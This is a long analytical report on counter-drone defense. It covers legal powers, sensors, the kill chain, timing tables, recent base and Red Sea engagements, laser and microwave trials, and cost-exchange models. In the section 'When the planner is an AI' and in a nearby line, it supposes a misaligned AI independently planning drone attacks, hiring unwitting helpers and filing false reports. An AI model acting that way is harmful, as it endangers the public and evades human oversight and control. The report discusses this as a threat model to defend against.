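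Most of what happened at the World Cup provides little evidence of how well the new powers work. The tournament began in June, before the rules existed, so the government swore in 60 state and local officers, five or six for each host city, as temporary federal officers who worked under federal supervision and authority. CSIS wrote in July that nobody had yet tested the new state and local authority under pressure. States were still preparing to use it in October, when 29 governors asked for more places at the FBI's center (Walsh, 2026, *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*). The country has about 18,000 police agencies, so training is likely to limit the program for years.

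The European Union sets common rules for registering and flying drones, but each country decides who may bring one down, usually the police or the armed forces. Private jamming is generally illegal. Germany's constitution limits the army's role at home, and in October 2025 its cabinet approved a bill to let the federal police shoot drones down. Britain announced the same month that it would give troops more power to shoot them down over military bases. A European city's protection therefore depends on national law and on how quickly an officer with the right equipment can arrive.

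### The danger to people below

Shooting at a drone is more dangerous over a full stadium than over a battlefield, where soldiers can usually fire without worrying much about where it falls. In a stadium, the drone, its explosives and the bullets all land on people. Even a successful interception can do damage. During Spiderweb, a fragment of a drone that Russian forces shot down hit the roof of an apartment building near Ryazan.

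Jamming a drone may make it fall or drift, and may disrupt other radio signals, including those that ambulances and police rely on. Agencies still use jamming when they think the risk is worth taking. For example, the Secret Service jammed a drone at the Army-Navy football game in Baltimore in December 2025 while the president was attending (*Secret Service Jammed Drone During Army-Navy Game in Baltimore*, 2026).

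The World Cup's organizers preferred gentler methods of stopping drones. CSIS describes one system that catches a drone in a net and tows it away, and another that takes over the control link and lands the drone at a chosen spot. Officials expected to have about 90 seconds to decide what to do after detecting a drone. Taking over the link is probably the safest method above a crowd, but it fails against an autonomous drone that has no link. Such drones may therefore be a bigger problem for civilian defenders than for armies, which can shoot when electronic methods fail.

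### Drones over airports and bases

On September 22, 2025, Copenhagen Airport stopped flights for almost four hours after police reported two or three large drones nearby. Police watched the drones but decided not to shoot them down, because one might have fallen on passengers, aircraft or fuel tanks. The drones then disappeared. Denmark's prime minister said she could not rule out Russia, which denied involvement. Police recovered no drone and, in the following months, did not publicly establish who had flown the drones or from where.

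The US military had a similar experience at Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, where drones appeared over 17 days in December 2023. The law let troops shoot only at an immediate threat, and officials worried that jamming would disrupt emergency calls. The Air Force moved some of its fighters to another base, and nobody publicly identified the operators.

Drone sightings can also be wrong. After a wave of reports in New Jersey in late 2024, federal agencies concluded that people had mostly seen lawful drones, ordinary aircraft and stars. If defenders close an airport after every report, a prankster or an AI that can make convincing false reports can do damage without flying anything.

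### When the planner is an AI

Most of these measures still apply when a person uses an AI to plan an attack, because that person has to obtain the drone and may fear prison. The AI company may also notice the requests and tell the police.

A misaligned AI acting for itself has no family who might notice a change in its behavior, and the threat of prison can't deter it. Registration would lead the police to the person whose name it had used. Accomplices who knew they were helping with a crime could still expose it.

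Unwitting helpers are harder to deal with than knowing ones. The most useful checks are those that work even when the helper suspects nothing, such as inspecting cargo, confirming that a business customer exists, and watching the roads around important sites. CSIS recommends constant surveillance near military bases for this reason. A country can't search every truck, but it can look more carefully at those that stop near a few dozen bases or power stations. Doing the same for every crowded street would be far too expensive.

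Controls on explosives remain useful because they work the same way no matter who planned the attack, but checks on purchases or cargo can't stop a hijacked machine.

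## Finding and stopping drones in flight

Once a hostile drone is in the air, defenders have to complete the kill chain before it reaches its target. Armies divide the chain in slightly different ways, but it has seven main steps:

1. Detect: notice that something is in the air.
2. Locate: find its position and height.
3. Identify: work out what it is and whether it is hostile.
4. Track: follow it precisely enough to aim a weapon.
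5. Decide: choose whether to act, and how.
6. Defeat: destroy the drone or make it fail.
7. Assess: check that it has stopped, and try again if it hasn't.

A mistake at any step can let the drone through, so a good defense needs more than a good weapon. If a crew gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and a mistake at one step doesn't affect the others, it gets all seven steps right only about 70 percent of the time.

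On January 28, 2024, a one-way attack drone hit soldiers' housing at Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, killing three people and injuring 40. According to Pettyjohn and Campbell, the final investigation found that the radar had detected the drone. The crew had dismissed the signal as too far away, too slow, or possibly birds or trash. Nobody decided to use a weapon against it, so better weapons would not have saved anyone. Early reports had suggested that the defenders had not detected the drone or had mistaken it for an American one that was landing at the time.

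### Sensors and what they miss

Radar usually gives the earliest warning. It sends out radio waves and measures the reflections. It works in the dark and in bad weather, and can follow many objects at once. *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a July 2026 study by the US Congressional Budget Office, puts radar's range against small drones at about 10 km, the longest of any sensor it considered. But hills, trees and buildings block radar, and its transmissions can give away its position. Small drones can also look like birds or swaying trees on radar. Operators may have to sort through dozens of false alarms unless they set the software to ignore such objects, in which case they may miss a drone.

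A radio receiver can detect the link between a drone and its pilot from about 4 km away. The simplest receivers are so cheap and light that most Russian and Ukrainian soldiers carry one. They work less well in cities, where radio stations and other transmitters make the drone's signal harder to pick out.

An ordinary camera can detect a small drone about 3 km away in good light. A heat-sensing infrared camera reaches only about 2 km but also works in darkness. Fog, rain and smoke weaken both. Cameras are most useful for identifying a drone, because a picture can show its model.

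Microphones are cheap and use little power, but their range is short and city noise interferes with detection. Engineers also have to train the system on the sound of each kind of drone, and repeat some of that work if they move the microphones. Ukraine's microphone network works against Shahed drones partly because their engines make a distinctive noise.

A radio receiver cannot detect a small drone that sends no radio signal. Other sensors can, but they tend to detect it late because a battery-powered quadcopter is quiet, gives off little heat and reflects little radar energy. Defenders therefore combine sensors. For example, a microphone might give the first alert, and radar or a camera with a laser rangefinder would then find the drone's exact position. Radar will usually have to give the first warning of a quiet drone that sends no radio signal, and a camera will have to identify it.

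### How much time the defenders have

The time available to stop a drone is the distance at which defenders detect it, divided by its speed. A drone flying at 185 km/h, about the speed of a Shahed-136, arrives 195 seconds after they detect it 10 km away. A jet-powered drone flying at 450 km/h covers the same distance in 80 seconds. A quadcopter flying at 20 meters per second takes 100 seconds to arrive from 2 km away.

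The table shows one way to divide up this time. In this example, the defenders launch 300 km/h interceptor drones from the target against the two faster drones, and fire a gun with a range of 1 km at the quadcopter. The times for the human steps are made up, but the interceptors' flight times are calculated from the speeds.

| Step | Propeller drone, 185 km/h | Jet drone, 450 km/h | Quadcopter, 72 km/h |
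|---|---|---|---|
| Locate and start tracking | 20 s | 8 s | 10 s |
| Identify | 40 s | 7 s | 25 s |
| Decide | 15 s | 5 s | 15 s |
| First attempt to stop it | 46 s | 36 s | 15 s |
| Assess | 10 s | 4 s | 5 s |
| Second attempt | 24 s | 12 s | 15 s |
| Time left | 40 s | 8 s | 15 s |
| Total | 195 s | 80 s | 100 s |

A crew working by hand could handle the propeller drone. The crew has 75 seconds before the first launch, and the interceptor meets the drone 3.8 km away. If it misses, a second interceptor can still reach the drone 2 km from the target. Against the jet drone, the same 75 seconds of preparation would leave only five seconds. To get two attempts, the crew would have to find the drone, identify it and decide whether to engage it within 20 seconds. An interceptor flying at 300 km/h would also have to meet the jet drone head-on, because it could not catch up from behind.

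Automation is therefore needed first in tracking and identification. Pettyjohn and Campbell found that American crews in the Middle East used radar software from the 1990s that could require 14 menus and clicks before they fired. At a second and a half per click, that would use up the whole 20 seconds. With better software, a person could still approve the shot. But if 30 jet drones arrived together, people would have less than three seconds to consider each one, so they would have to approve whole groups or set the rules in advance.

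Detecting drones farther away also helps. Each extra kilometer adds about 19 seconds against the propeller drone and 8 against the jet.

### The trade-off in identification

Defenders can save time by accepting weaker evidence that a drone is hostile, but they will then make more mistakes. When two drones attacked al-Tanf, an American base in Syria, in October 2023, the rules required the crew to identify a drone by sight before firing. This took too long, and the first drone hit the base. One soldier said that if you wait to see a drone on camera, you "see it all the way to the crash". The crew acted faster against the second drone and destroyed it.

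Crews at several bases then adopted a looser rule. They treated an object as hostile if it was heading for the base through airspace closed to American aircraft, at the height and speed of known enemy drones. The rule saved time, but it works only where defenders know what all the friendly aircraft are doing. Over a city full of hobbyists' drones, defenders using it would treat many harmless drones as hostile.

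American forces have made this kind of mistake at home. According to Scoles, in *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms*, the border agency fired a laser near Fort Bliss, Texas, in February 2026 at what may have been a party balloon. Two weeks later the military shot down one of the border agency's drones with a laser. Better sharing of flight plans might have prevented either mistake, but faster weapons and software would not have.

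### Ways to stop a drone

The ranges below are approximate, and several depend on the model and the target. They come mostly from CBO and from Pettyjohn and Campbell.

| Method | Range | Shots available | Bad weather | Targets at once | Needs the drone to have a radio link? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming the radio link | 1.5 to 3 km, or 500 m if handheld | No limit while there is power | Little effect | Many with broad noise, one if aimed at a single link | Yes |
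| False navigation signals | Depends on power | No limit while there is power | Little effect | Many | No, but the drone must use satellite navigation |
| Guns | Up to a few km | Many rounds, but each drone may take dozens | Makes aiming by camera harder | One per gun | No |
| Guided rockets | A few km from the ground | 14 on a fighter with two launchers | Cloud and fog can block the guiding laser | One per rocket | No |
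| Missiles | About 14 km for small ones, hundreds of km for the largest | Few | Little effect if radar guides them | One per missile | No |
| Interceptor drones | About 10 km | As many as are ready to launch | Wind and poor visibility | Usually one per drone | No |
| Lasers | A few km, up to 10 for the largest | No limit while power and cooling last | Fog, dust and humidity weaken the beam | One | No |
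| High-power microwaves | A few km | No limit while there is power | Less effect than on lasers | Many | No |

Jammers either fill a range of frequencies with noise or interfere with one drone's link. Broad noise can affect many drones, but it also disrupts friendly radios. A jammer aimed at one link has to stay on it until the drone stops trying to reconnect, which takes time, and drones with better radios can switch frequencies. An enemy can also use a jammer's signal to locate the jammer.

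A defender can jam the satellite signal a drone uses to navigate, so that it drifts off course, or send a false signal that leads it to the wrong place. Russian jamming made most American drones ineffective in Ukraine. A drone can navigate without satellites by measuring its own movements or comparing the ground with a stored map, but the extra equipment makes it more expensive.

Guns need to put many bullets into a small space. One American gun system fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute, while the cannon on a newer air-defense vehicle fires about 200. Pettyjohn and Campbell think the cannon fires too slowly to be used against small drones, but shells that explode near their target can make up for a low rate of fire.

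Guided rockets and missiles reach farther. A common type of rocket follows a laser that another aircraft or a ground crew points at the drone. Some missiles follow heat instead, which makes them unreliable against electric drones. The largest missiles can reach a drone hundreds of kilometers away, but an army has few of them and may need them to stop ballistic missiles.

Interceptor drones can circle overhead before an attack, and their crews can redirect them after launch. The US Army's main interceptor is the Coyote, a small jet-powered drone. The Army's planned drone-defense batteries would each have 15 to 20 launchers, each holding four interceptors, so a battery could have 60 to 80 ready. Some cheaper interceptors need very good pilots. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Counter-UAS*, a trade magazine article from spring 2026, quotes a Ukrainian analyst who said Ukraine had too few people trained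 to fly them at about 300 km/h. Software that steers the last stretch of the flight would reduce the skill defenders need, as it does for attackers.

A laser damages a drone by heating one spot, so it has to hold the beam there for what CBO estimates is tens of seconds. If a laser with a range of 3 km needed 20 seconds for each drone, it would have time to stop only two in a group flying toward it at 185 km/h. Weaker lasers can blind a drone's camera. CBO warns that a beam that misses can blind a person or damage a satellite.

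High-power microwaves can hit many drones at once, regardless of how the drones navigate, and Pettyjohn and Campbell consider microwave weapons the only good defense against a large swarm. These weapons may also damage the defenders' own electronics. Their range is short, so if they fail, defenders have little or no time to try anything else. Other weapons should therefore engage the drones first.

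### Why autonomy weakens electronic defense first

Defenders often use the same equipment to detect a drone's radio link and to jam it, so they can lose both an early warning and a weapon when a drone flies without a link.

CBO's design for a well-defended military base covers 8 km by 8 km and has four radars, 12 fixed systems that detect and jam radio links, 16 handheld jammers and four launch systems for interceptors. Of the 32 systems for stopping drones, 28 work only if the drone uses a radio link. Against autonomous drones, the base would still have its radars and interceptors, but it would lose the use of its jammers, which are its only weapons that don't run out of ammunition.

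Even simple autonomy can do this. The drones that militias launched at American bases in 2023 and 2024 mostly followed preprogrammed routes, like the early Shaheds. Software that recognizes targets gives the same advantage to small drones, which previously needed a pilot to find anything that moved.

False navigation signals are the next defense to become less effective, but only against drones that can navigate without satellites. Weapons that engage one drone at a time still work against a single autonomous drone, but have more trouble if software brings a large group to the target at once. Microwaves lose the least effectiveness because a drone without a pilot still depends on its electronics, though Pettyjohn and Campbell write that China will probably shield some of its drones against them.

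### American bases under attack

Iranian-backed militias attacked 13 American bases in Iraq, Syria and Jordan more than 170 times after war broke out between Israel and Hamas in October 2023. A brigade from the Army's 10th Mountain Division defended eight of the bases. Between October 18, 2023, and February 7, 2024, it shot down 93 of about 115 drones, or 81 percent. Most of the soldiers who shot them down were not air-defense specialists, and three of the soldiers shot down a total of 28 drones.

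The record was good, but the attacks were small. Drones usually came one or two at a time. The largest attack had five, arriving 15 minutes apart, so the crew could deal with each one before the next appeared. The militias never combined drones with cruise or ballistic missiles. If all five drones had arrived together, the crew would have had to track and stop them in the time it normally had for one.

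Better radar seems to have helped a great deal. Most of the radars reached about 6.5 km, which gives roughly two minutes' warning of a Shahed-136 and only one of the faster Qasef, also an Iranian design. A newer model reached about 19 km and was better at filtering out false alarms. Al-Asad Airbase in Iraq, which had this radar and flat surroundings, at one point intercepted 39 drones in a row. However, bases differed in both geography and equipment, so the results can't be attributed to the radar alone.

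The brigade had so few Coyotes, its most reliable interceptors, that soldiers moved them between bases almost every day. This was possible because the roads and airfields between the bases were fairly safe and attacks came at a steady pace. If an enemy had struck all eight bases on the same night, some would have been short of interceptors.

### The battle in the Red Sea

In November 2023 the Houthis, an armed movement that controls part of Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea. By January 2025, American ships and aircraft had shot down an estimated 480 Houthi drones. Only 18 percent of the Houthis' attacks on shipping did damage, mostly to merchant ships, and none directly damaged an American warship.

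Navy destroyers had much stronger defenses than the bases. They carried several kinds of missile, a 5-inch gun and a rapid-fire gun for the last moments before impact, and fighters could meet drones far from the ships. This mattered because there was often very little time. One ship's captain said many engagements took 9 to 20 seconds. In at least one case, a cruise missile got past the outer layers, and the rapid-fire gun destroyed it within a mile of the ship.

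At first the Navy took almost 40 days to send an engagement's radar data home, study it and work out what to do better. By the end it routinely took less than 48 hours. Sailors also found that the 5-inch gun, which has 600 shells and fires 16 to 20 a minute, worked against slow drones, which saved missiles for harder targets.

To achieve this success, the Navy fired 240 air-defense missiles at drones and missiles, and its secretary called the remaining stocks "dangerously low". It normally fired its longest-range weapon first and about two interceptors at each incoming missile. That gives a ship the most chances to survive one attack but leaves it with fewer missiles for the next, and it can't easily reload at sea. Ukraine does roughly the opposite against Shahed drones, using gun trucks first and keeping its best missiles in reserve.

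Bombing also contributed to the result. American and British forces struck drones and missiles in Yemen before the Houthis could launch them. The United States stepped up its bombing in March 2025, and within a month it reported 55 percent fewer drone attacks. A country can bomb weapons before they are launched when it knows who is attacking and where they store them. It would have much more trouble against someone misusing AI who kept a few drones in an apartment, or an AI that hired strangers to store them.

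Even experienced crews made serious mistakes during the campaign, including shooting down an American fighter from their own side. The Navy used an AI-supported system called Maven to combine data from ships and aircraft, but the shared picture was delayed, and operators still had to tell apart friends, enemies and false radar signals under great pressure.

### A simulated war with China

Pettyjohn and Campbell also ran a tabletop exercise, a simulated war in which people make decisions around a map. The scenario began 42 days into a war over Taiwan, when both sides had used up most of their advanced long-range missiles. Three teams played American planners responding to six Chinese attacks that the organizers had written in advance.

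Three attacks hit Marines on Yonaguni, a small Japanese island near Taiwan, and three hit air bases on Mindanao in the Philippines. The easiest attacks to stop used small groups of propeller or jet drones that arrived a minute or two apart. One of the harder attacks combined 35 drones with four cruise missiles and a ballistic missile. Another used about 220 small drones that coordinated without human help and reorganized themselves after losses.

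The Marines had ample defenses against the first two attacks on Yonaguni. The island covers less than 11 square miles, so weapons at one position could also protect others. The bases on Mindanao were about 100 miles apart, so each needed its own sensors and weapons, and there weren't enough for every base. Spreading aircraft across several bases makes them harder to destroy in one attack but requires more short-range defenses.

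The paper concluded that some drones would always get through. Weapons that stop drones one by one would eventually run out of ammunition or fail to aim at the next drone in time. The paper recommended microwaves for large swarms, AI to match weapons to targets, large stocks of simpler weapons such as guns and rockets, and more passive defense.

An exercise like this can reveal weak points in a plan, but it can't measure how many drones would get through in a real war. The organizers chose the attacks and estimated the ranges of imaginary Chinese drones. They also gave the American teams small numbers of lasers and microwave weapons that the armed forces had not yet proven in combat. The difference between Yonaguni and Mindanao is probably the most reliable finding, because it depends more on distance than on guesses about technology.

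### Trials of microwaves and lasers

Governments and manufacturers have reported successful trials of microwave weapons. In April 2025 the British government said an army radio-wave weapon had hit several drones at once with almost instant effect (Ruitenberg, 2025, *In first, British Army uses radio-wave weapon to knock out drone swarm*). The following month the US Army successfully tested a microwave weapon during an exercise in the Philippines. Scoles reports that a prototype based on the company Epirus's Leonidas system brought down all 12 drones in a group at a Pentagon demonstration in New Mexico in June 2026.

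The manufacturers' numbers are larger:

- Epirus's Leonidas disabled 49 drones in one engagement in August 2025, and in December a drone that its pilot controlled through a fiber-optic cable.
- Raytheon said in February 2026 that a reusable version of the Coyote had defeated several swarms during an army exercise.
- Lockheed Martin announced a flying microwave weapon that it said could stop up to 50 drones in a mission, according to Tyson (2026), in *Lockheed Martin unveils counter-drone system*.
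- The Turkish company Aselsan claimed to have disabled 51 fiber-optic drones at once, as reported by Morales (2026), in *Defense firm’s EMP ‘Dragon’ weapon fries 51 jam-proof drones simultaneously*.

These claims may well be true, and the Pentagon's demonstration makes them more believable. But a dozen drones is far fewer than 50, and "up to 50" is a maximum, not an expected result. There is good evidence that microwaves can stop several drones at once, but much less evidence about how often they would stop a large group in combat.

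Lasers have a longer and less impressive record. In 2024 the US Army sent four vehicles with 50-kilowatt lasers to the Middle East, where soldiers found them cumbersome and ineffective. EX2's *US Navy demonstrates High Energy Laser in DOT&E trial* reports that the Pentagon's test office confirmed a laser on the destroyer USS Preble had worked against a drone that year. Lockheed Martin, which makes the laser, later said it had succeeded against four drones at sea, according to Defense Daily's *HELIOS Shipboard Laser System Successfully Tested In Counter-UAS Uses*. Israel has used its 100-kilowatt Iron Beam in combat, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense*.

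The United States is now buying laser weapons in larger numbers. In September 2026 the Army announced a contract worth nearly $500 million with the manufacturer AeroVironment, according to *Pentagon IDs companies and systems that will participate in high-energy laser ‘shoot-off’* (Harper, 2026). The company called it the country's first production contract for such weapons and expects to deliver dozens of them over the coming years. The Pentagon also chose seven lasers, including one from an AeroVironment subsidiary, for a competition in Utah. The competition is due to begin by mid-December 2026, and the Pentagon plans to immediately order the lasers that do well.

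A year-long trial at five American bases may provide better evidence than another demonstration. It involves three lasers and one microwave weapon (*Pentagon Selects Four Directed-Energy Systems for Counter-Drone Pilot Program*, 2026). Ordinary service members will operate and maintain the weapons, so the military can find out how often they break and how much power they need. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who leads the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, said the science works but the military still has to learn how to use the weapons on a working base (Vincent, *U.S. military to host directed energy ‘shoot-off’ amid governmentwide counter-drone push*, 2026).

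In March 2026 the task force and the aviation regulator tested whether an anti-drone laser would shut off automatically to protect aircraft, and measured what the beam did to aircraft materials. The regulator concluded that the system posed minimal risk to air traffic. That finding does not show how well the laser stops drones, and a laser that often shuts off to protect passing aircraft may miss its chance to fire.

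### How to judge a test

The first thing to check in a trial is its targets. Pettyjohn and Campbell found that American trials often used unrealistic stand-ins for enemy drones. Prototypes easily defeated these at home, but in the Middle East every prototype failed against real Iranian-made drones. All of the brigade's successful interceptions came from established weapons such as guns and Coyotes. A useful target should match the real drone's speed, size, materials and way of navigating. For example, jamming a radio-controlled target is no evidence that the jammer would stop an autonomous one.

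A test's value also depends on how much of the kill chain it covers. If the crew knows when the drones will come and from which direction, the test mostly measures the weapon and skips detection and identification, so the defenses at Tower 22 would have passed it. A harder trial would include friendly aircraft, birds and false alarms, and ordinary soldiers would run the system instead of the manufacturer's engineers.

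A weapon that succeeds in 12 out of 12 independent attempts could still have a failure rate of up to about 22 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The 12 drones in New Mexico fell together under the same conditions, so the demonstration was statistically closer to one success than to 12 independent ones. The 39 interceptions in a row at al-Asad are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they are a selected run of successes. The brigade's full record of 93 out of about 115 is a better guide, at least for small attacks by that kind of drone.

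Official trials have improved in some ways. Everstine's *U.S. Army Counter UAS Demo Aims To Replicate Current Threats* reports that an April 2025 test used targets modeled on real threats. In 2026 Ross's task force introduced common standards so that agencies can compare results. The U.S. Army's *Joint interagency task force enables standardized counter-UAS assessment* describes their first use, at an exercise where a technical team recorded each system's performance and soldiers gave their opinions. Tests around Washington also included day and night flights.

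Independent oversight has weakened, however. In May 2025 the defense secretary ordered the Pentagon's independent test office to cut its staff. Some of its officers told GAO, Congress's audit agency, that the armed forces might use a faster purchasing route to avoid certain tests under realistic conditions. Rapid purchasing makes sense when drones change every few months, but it also means soldiers may again be the first to discover that a weapon works only against practice targets.

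## Working out the cost of defense and when it is overwhelmed

A weapon that passes a realistic test can still be a poor choice if it costs too much or factories make too few. The usual way to compare costs is the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender spends to stop an attack divided by what the attacker spends on it.

### What the cost-exchange ratio leaves out

The best-known cost ratio is for shooting down a Shahed drone with a Patriot, an American air-defense missile. The defense news site C4ISRNET reported in March 2026 that a Patriot interceptor cost over $3 million and a Shahed as little as $35,000, so the defender spends about $85 for every dollar the attacker spends. One of Ukraine's interceptor drones cost $3,000 to $5,000. At $4,000, the defender spends about 11 cents for every dollar the attacker spends.

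Both ratios hold only if every shot hits. President Zelenskyy put the interceptor drones' average success rate at over 60 percent. At 60 percent, destroying a Shahed takes 1.67 interceptors on average and costs about $6,700, which raises the ratio to 0.19. Extra shots cost far more when they are missiles. Firing two Patriots at every drone gives a ratio of about 170.

The ratio also includes only the cost of what the defender fires. A power station needs radar, crews and interceptors every night, including nights when nobody attacks. The attacker can choose one night and one target, and doesn't have to pay for readiness everywhere else.

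The value of the target matters too. The 117 drones that took off in Ukraine's Spiderweb attack cost about $117,000 in total, according to Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower*. Even by the lower counts, they destroyed about a dozen aircraft, mostly bombers. If Russia had stopped every drone by spending 85 times what the drones cost, it would have spent about $10 million, much less than the aircraft were worth.

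A crew deciding whether to fire should compare the price of the interceptor with the damage it would probably prevent. Suppose a Shahed is flying toward a $10 million transformer, and a $3 million Patriot has a 90 percent chance of stopping it. Firing would prevent $9 million in damage on average. It would still be a mistake if this was the last Patriot and a ballistic missile arrived an hour later.

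The ratio also doesn't show which side can afford to pay. Ukraine's military spending is less than half of Russia's but takes up an estimated 40 percent of its economy, so Ukraine would run out of money first even at a ratio of 1. A rich city, by contrast, can easily outspend a lone attacker with ten $500 drones. It could spend $500,000, or 100 times as much as the attacker, to protect one stadium, but it could not do this for every school and shopping street.

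### Stockpiles can run out before money does

Lockheed Martin made about 600 of the most advanced Patriot interceptors in 2025. Just Security reports that Ukraine used about 700 in four months of the following winter. That is three and a half times the rate at which the company made them, and other countries wanted them too. The 700 missiles were worth over $2 billion, but more money would not have produced more missiles that winter.

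Gulf states had a similar problem in March 2026, when Iran launched hundreds of Shahed drones at them. Their American air defenses worked as intended, but their stocks of interceptors fell quickly.

Interceptor drones are much easier to make than Patriot missiles. By early 2026, Ukrainian companies could produce up to 1,000 a day, more than the number of advanced Patriots Lockheed Martin makes in a year. Each Shahed that an interceptor drone destroys may save a Patriot for a ballistic missile, which no small drone can stop. But the supply of these cheap drones is vulnerable because almost 89 percent of Ukraine's drone makers depend on Chinese components.

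### What each hit costs the attacker

CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* looks at the attacker's costs instead. It uses Ukrainian air force reports on more than 14,700 one-way attack drones that Russia launched between September 2022 and December 2024. The reports gave too little detail to work out what Ukraine spent on stopping them, so the researchers could not calculate a cost-exchange ratio. Ukraine stopped many drones with machine guns and false navigation signals, which cost far less than Patriots, so its average ratio was probably far below 85.

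About 90 percent of the Shahed drones failed to reach their targets. Each drone cost $35,000, so Russia paid roughly $350,000 for every target it struck. The cheapest missile by this measure was probably the Kh-22, a large cruise missile, at around $1 million per target. However, a Kh-22 carries a warhead of about 1,000 kg and a Shahed carries one of about 50 kg, so the missile was about seven times cheaper per kilogram delivered. The Shahed is the cheaper choice only when a small explosion will do enough damage.

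An attacker's cost per hit rises steeply as a defense gets close to perfect. Stopping half of all Shaheds doubles the cost, from $35,000 to $70,000. Raising the share stopped from 90 to 95 percent doubles it from $350,000 to $700,000, and at 99 percent it reaches $3.5 million. The last few percentage points could therefore do the most to convince a state that attacking isn't worth it. They would have less effect on someone who plans a single attack and doesn't care about the price.

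The $350,000 figure is probably too high for a real Shahed. The air force reports did not separate Shaheds from cheaper drones and decoys, and CSIS notes that real Shaheds may have been more cost-effective than the average. Drones that miss can also help the attacker, because they keep the defenders busy while missiles get through.

### A formula for expected hits

The offense-defense balance is how much an attacker must invest, relative to the defender, to reach a given chance of success. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask how it changes when both sides invest more. For missiles fired at a ship, they use a simple model with four quantities:

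- A is the number of attacking missiles or drones.
- D is the number of interceptors.
- P is the chance that an interceptor destroys its target.
- Q is the chance that an attacker hits if no interceptor destroys it.

The defender divides the interceptors evenly, so each attacker faces D/A of them. An interceptor fails with probability 1 − P. If one failure doesn't make another more likely, all the interceptors sent at an attacker fail with probability (1 − P)^(D/A). The attacker then hits with probability Q. Multiplying by the number of attackers gives:

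Expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose P is 0.6, every surviving attacker hits (Q = 1), and the defender has two interceptors for each attacker. An attacker survives both with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. An attack by 100 drones then produces 16 hits on average, and an attack by 1,000 produces 160. The defender has bought ten times as many interceptors for the larger attack and still suffers ten times as many hits. A ship that sinks after five hits would probably be lost in either attack.

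As an attack grows, the defender has to send more interceptors at each attacker to keep the number of hits the same. Limiting 100 attackers to one hit takes about five interceptors per attacker, and limiting 1,000 to one hit takes about seven and a half. The attack that is ten times as large therefore requires 15 times as many interceptors.

AI could affect most of the terms in the formula. Software that replaces pilots makes it easier to increase A, drones that dodge would lower P, and automatic guidance raises Q. If Q goes from 0.15 to 0.75, in line with the success rates that CSIS collected in Ukraine, the same number of leakers does five times as much damage.

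### One site or a hundred

If 100 Shaheds attack a site and the defender fires all its interceptors at once, it needs about 503 of them for only one Shahed to get through on average. At $4,000 each, the interceptors cost $2.0 million and the attack costs $3.5 million, so the defender spends 57 cents for each dollar the attacker spends.

Suppose the attacker can choose among 100 such sites that are too far apart to share interceptors. Each site needs its own 503 interceptors, because the defender doesn't know which site the attacker will choose. The total is 50,300 interceptors, which cost about $201 million, while the attack still costs $3.5 million.

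The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions. In each case there are 100 attackers and one gets through on average.

| Case | Interceptors | Defender's cost | Attacker's cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site, firing everything at once | 503 | $2.0 million | $3.5 million | 0.57 |
| One site, firing in two rounds | 248 | $1.0 million | $3.5 million | 0.28 |
| One site, firing again only after a miss | 165 | $0.66 million | $3.5 million | 0.19 |
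| 100 sites, no sharing | 50,300 | $201 million | $3.5 million | 57 |
| 100 sites, no sharing, firing again only after a miss | 19,000 | $76 million | $3.5 million | 22 |
| 100 sites in ten groups that share | 5,030 | $20 million | $3.5 million | 5.7 |
| 100 sites that all share | 503 | $2.0 million | $3.5 million | 0.57 |
| One site, $500 attackers, firing everything at once | 503 | $2.0 million | $50,000 | 40 |
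| One site, $500 attackers, firing again only after a miss | 165 | $0.66 million | $50,000 | 13 |
| 100 sites, $500 attackers, no sharing | 50,300 | $201 million | $50,000 | 4,000 |

Firing again only after a miss saves two thirds of the interceptors, because most attackers need only one or two. But the crew needs time for up to five attempts at the same drone, and if it first detects a Shahed 10 km away, it may have time for only two attempts. It could then send two interceptors at each drone and three more at any that survive, which would use about 248 interceptors. Earlier detection therefore saves money, because the crew has time to fire fewer interceptors at once. A site also needs spares in case more interceptors miss than expected, so the 100-site case allows 190 for each site instead of the average of 165.

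Sharing interceptors between sites makes the largest difference. C4ISRNET reports that one Ukrainian interceptor, the Sting, can fly over 300 km/h and reach targets about 25 km away, so sites in the same city could share a stock, but sites on opposite sides of a country could not. Ukraine has begun linking crews so that one can hand a target over to the next as it crosses their areas. Stopping Shaheds en route, before their target is known, has the same effect as sharing because one group of crews protects everything behind it. This fails when the attacker launches from behind those crews, as Ukraine did in Operation Spiderweb.

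One attack uses up only 503 of the interceptors that the $201 million buys, so the cost of being ready everywhere matters less in a long war. If Russia made 100 such attacks for $350 million, a defender that replaced the interceptors it used after each attack would have spent about $402 million. The ratio of the defender's spending to Russia's would be 1.15 instead of 57. But against a misuser who attacks once, nearly all the money goes to sites that nobody attacks. Interceptors can also become outdated before anyone needs them.

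Protecting even one site this way is expensive against $500 drones. To break even, interceptors would have to cost about $100 each if the defender fired them all at once, or about $300 if it fired again only after a miss. Davis (2025) calculates in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that an attacker could buy more than 130 FPV drones for the price of one Javelin, an American anti-tank missile. Even if only one in ten succeeded, they would hit 13 targets. Guns and barriers are usually better against FPV drones than $4,000 interceptors.

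### How far to trust the numbers

If each of 100 drones has a 1 percent chance of getting through, one will get through on average, and there is a 63 percent chance that at least one does. A defender who wanted a 95 percent chance of stopping them all would need about 827 interceptors, costing $3.3 million. This is nearly as much as the attack costs, but it may be worth paying at a site where a single hit would be a disaster.

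The success rate matters even more. C4ISRNET also reports that interceptor drones flew about 6,300 sorties in February 2026 and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones. That is roughly 24 percent per flight, far below Zelenskyy's 60 percent. The two figures may measure different things, since a pilot can take off and never find a target, and some interceptors may return for another flight. If the chance of success were 24 percent, stopping all but one of 100 Shaheds would take about 1,680 interceptors launched at once. They would cost $6.7 million, almost twice what the attacker would pay.

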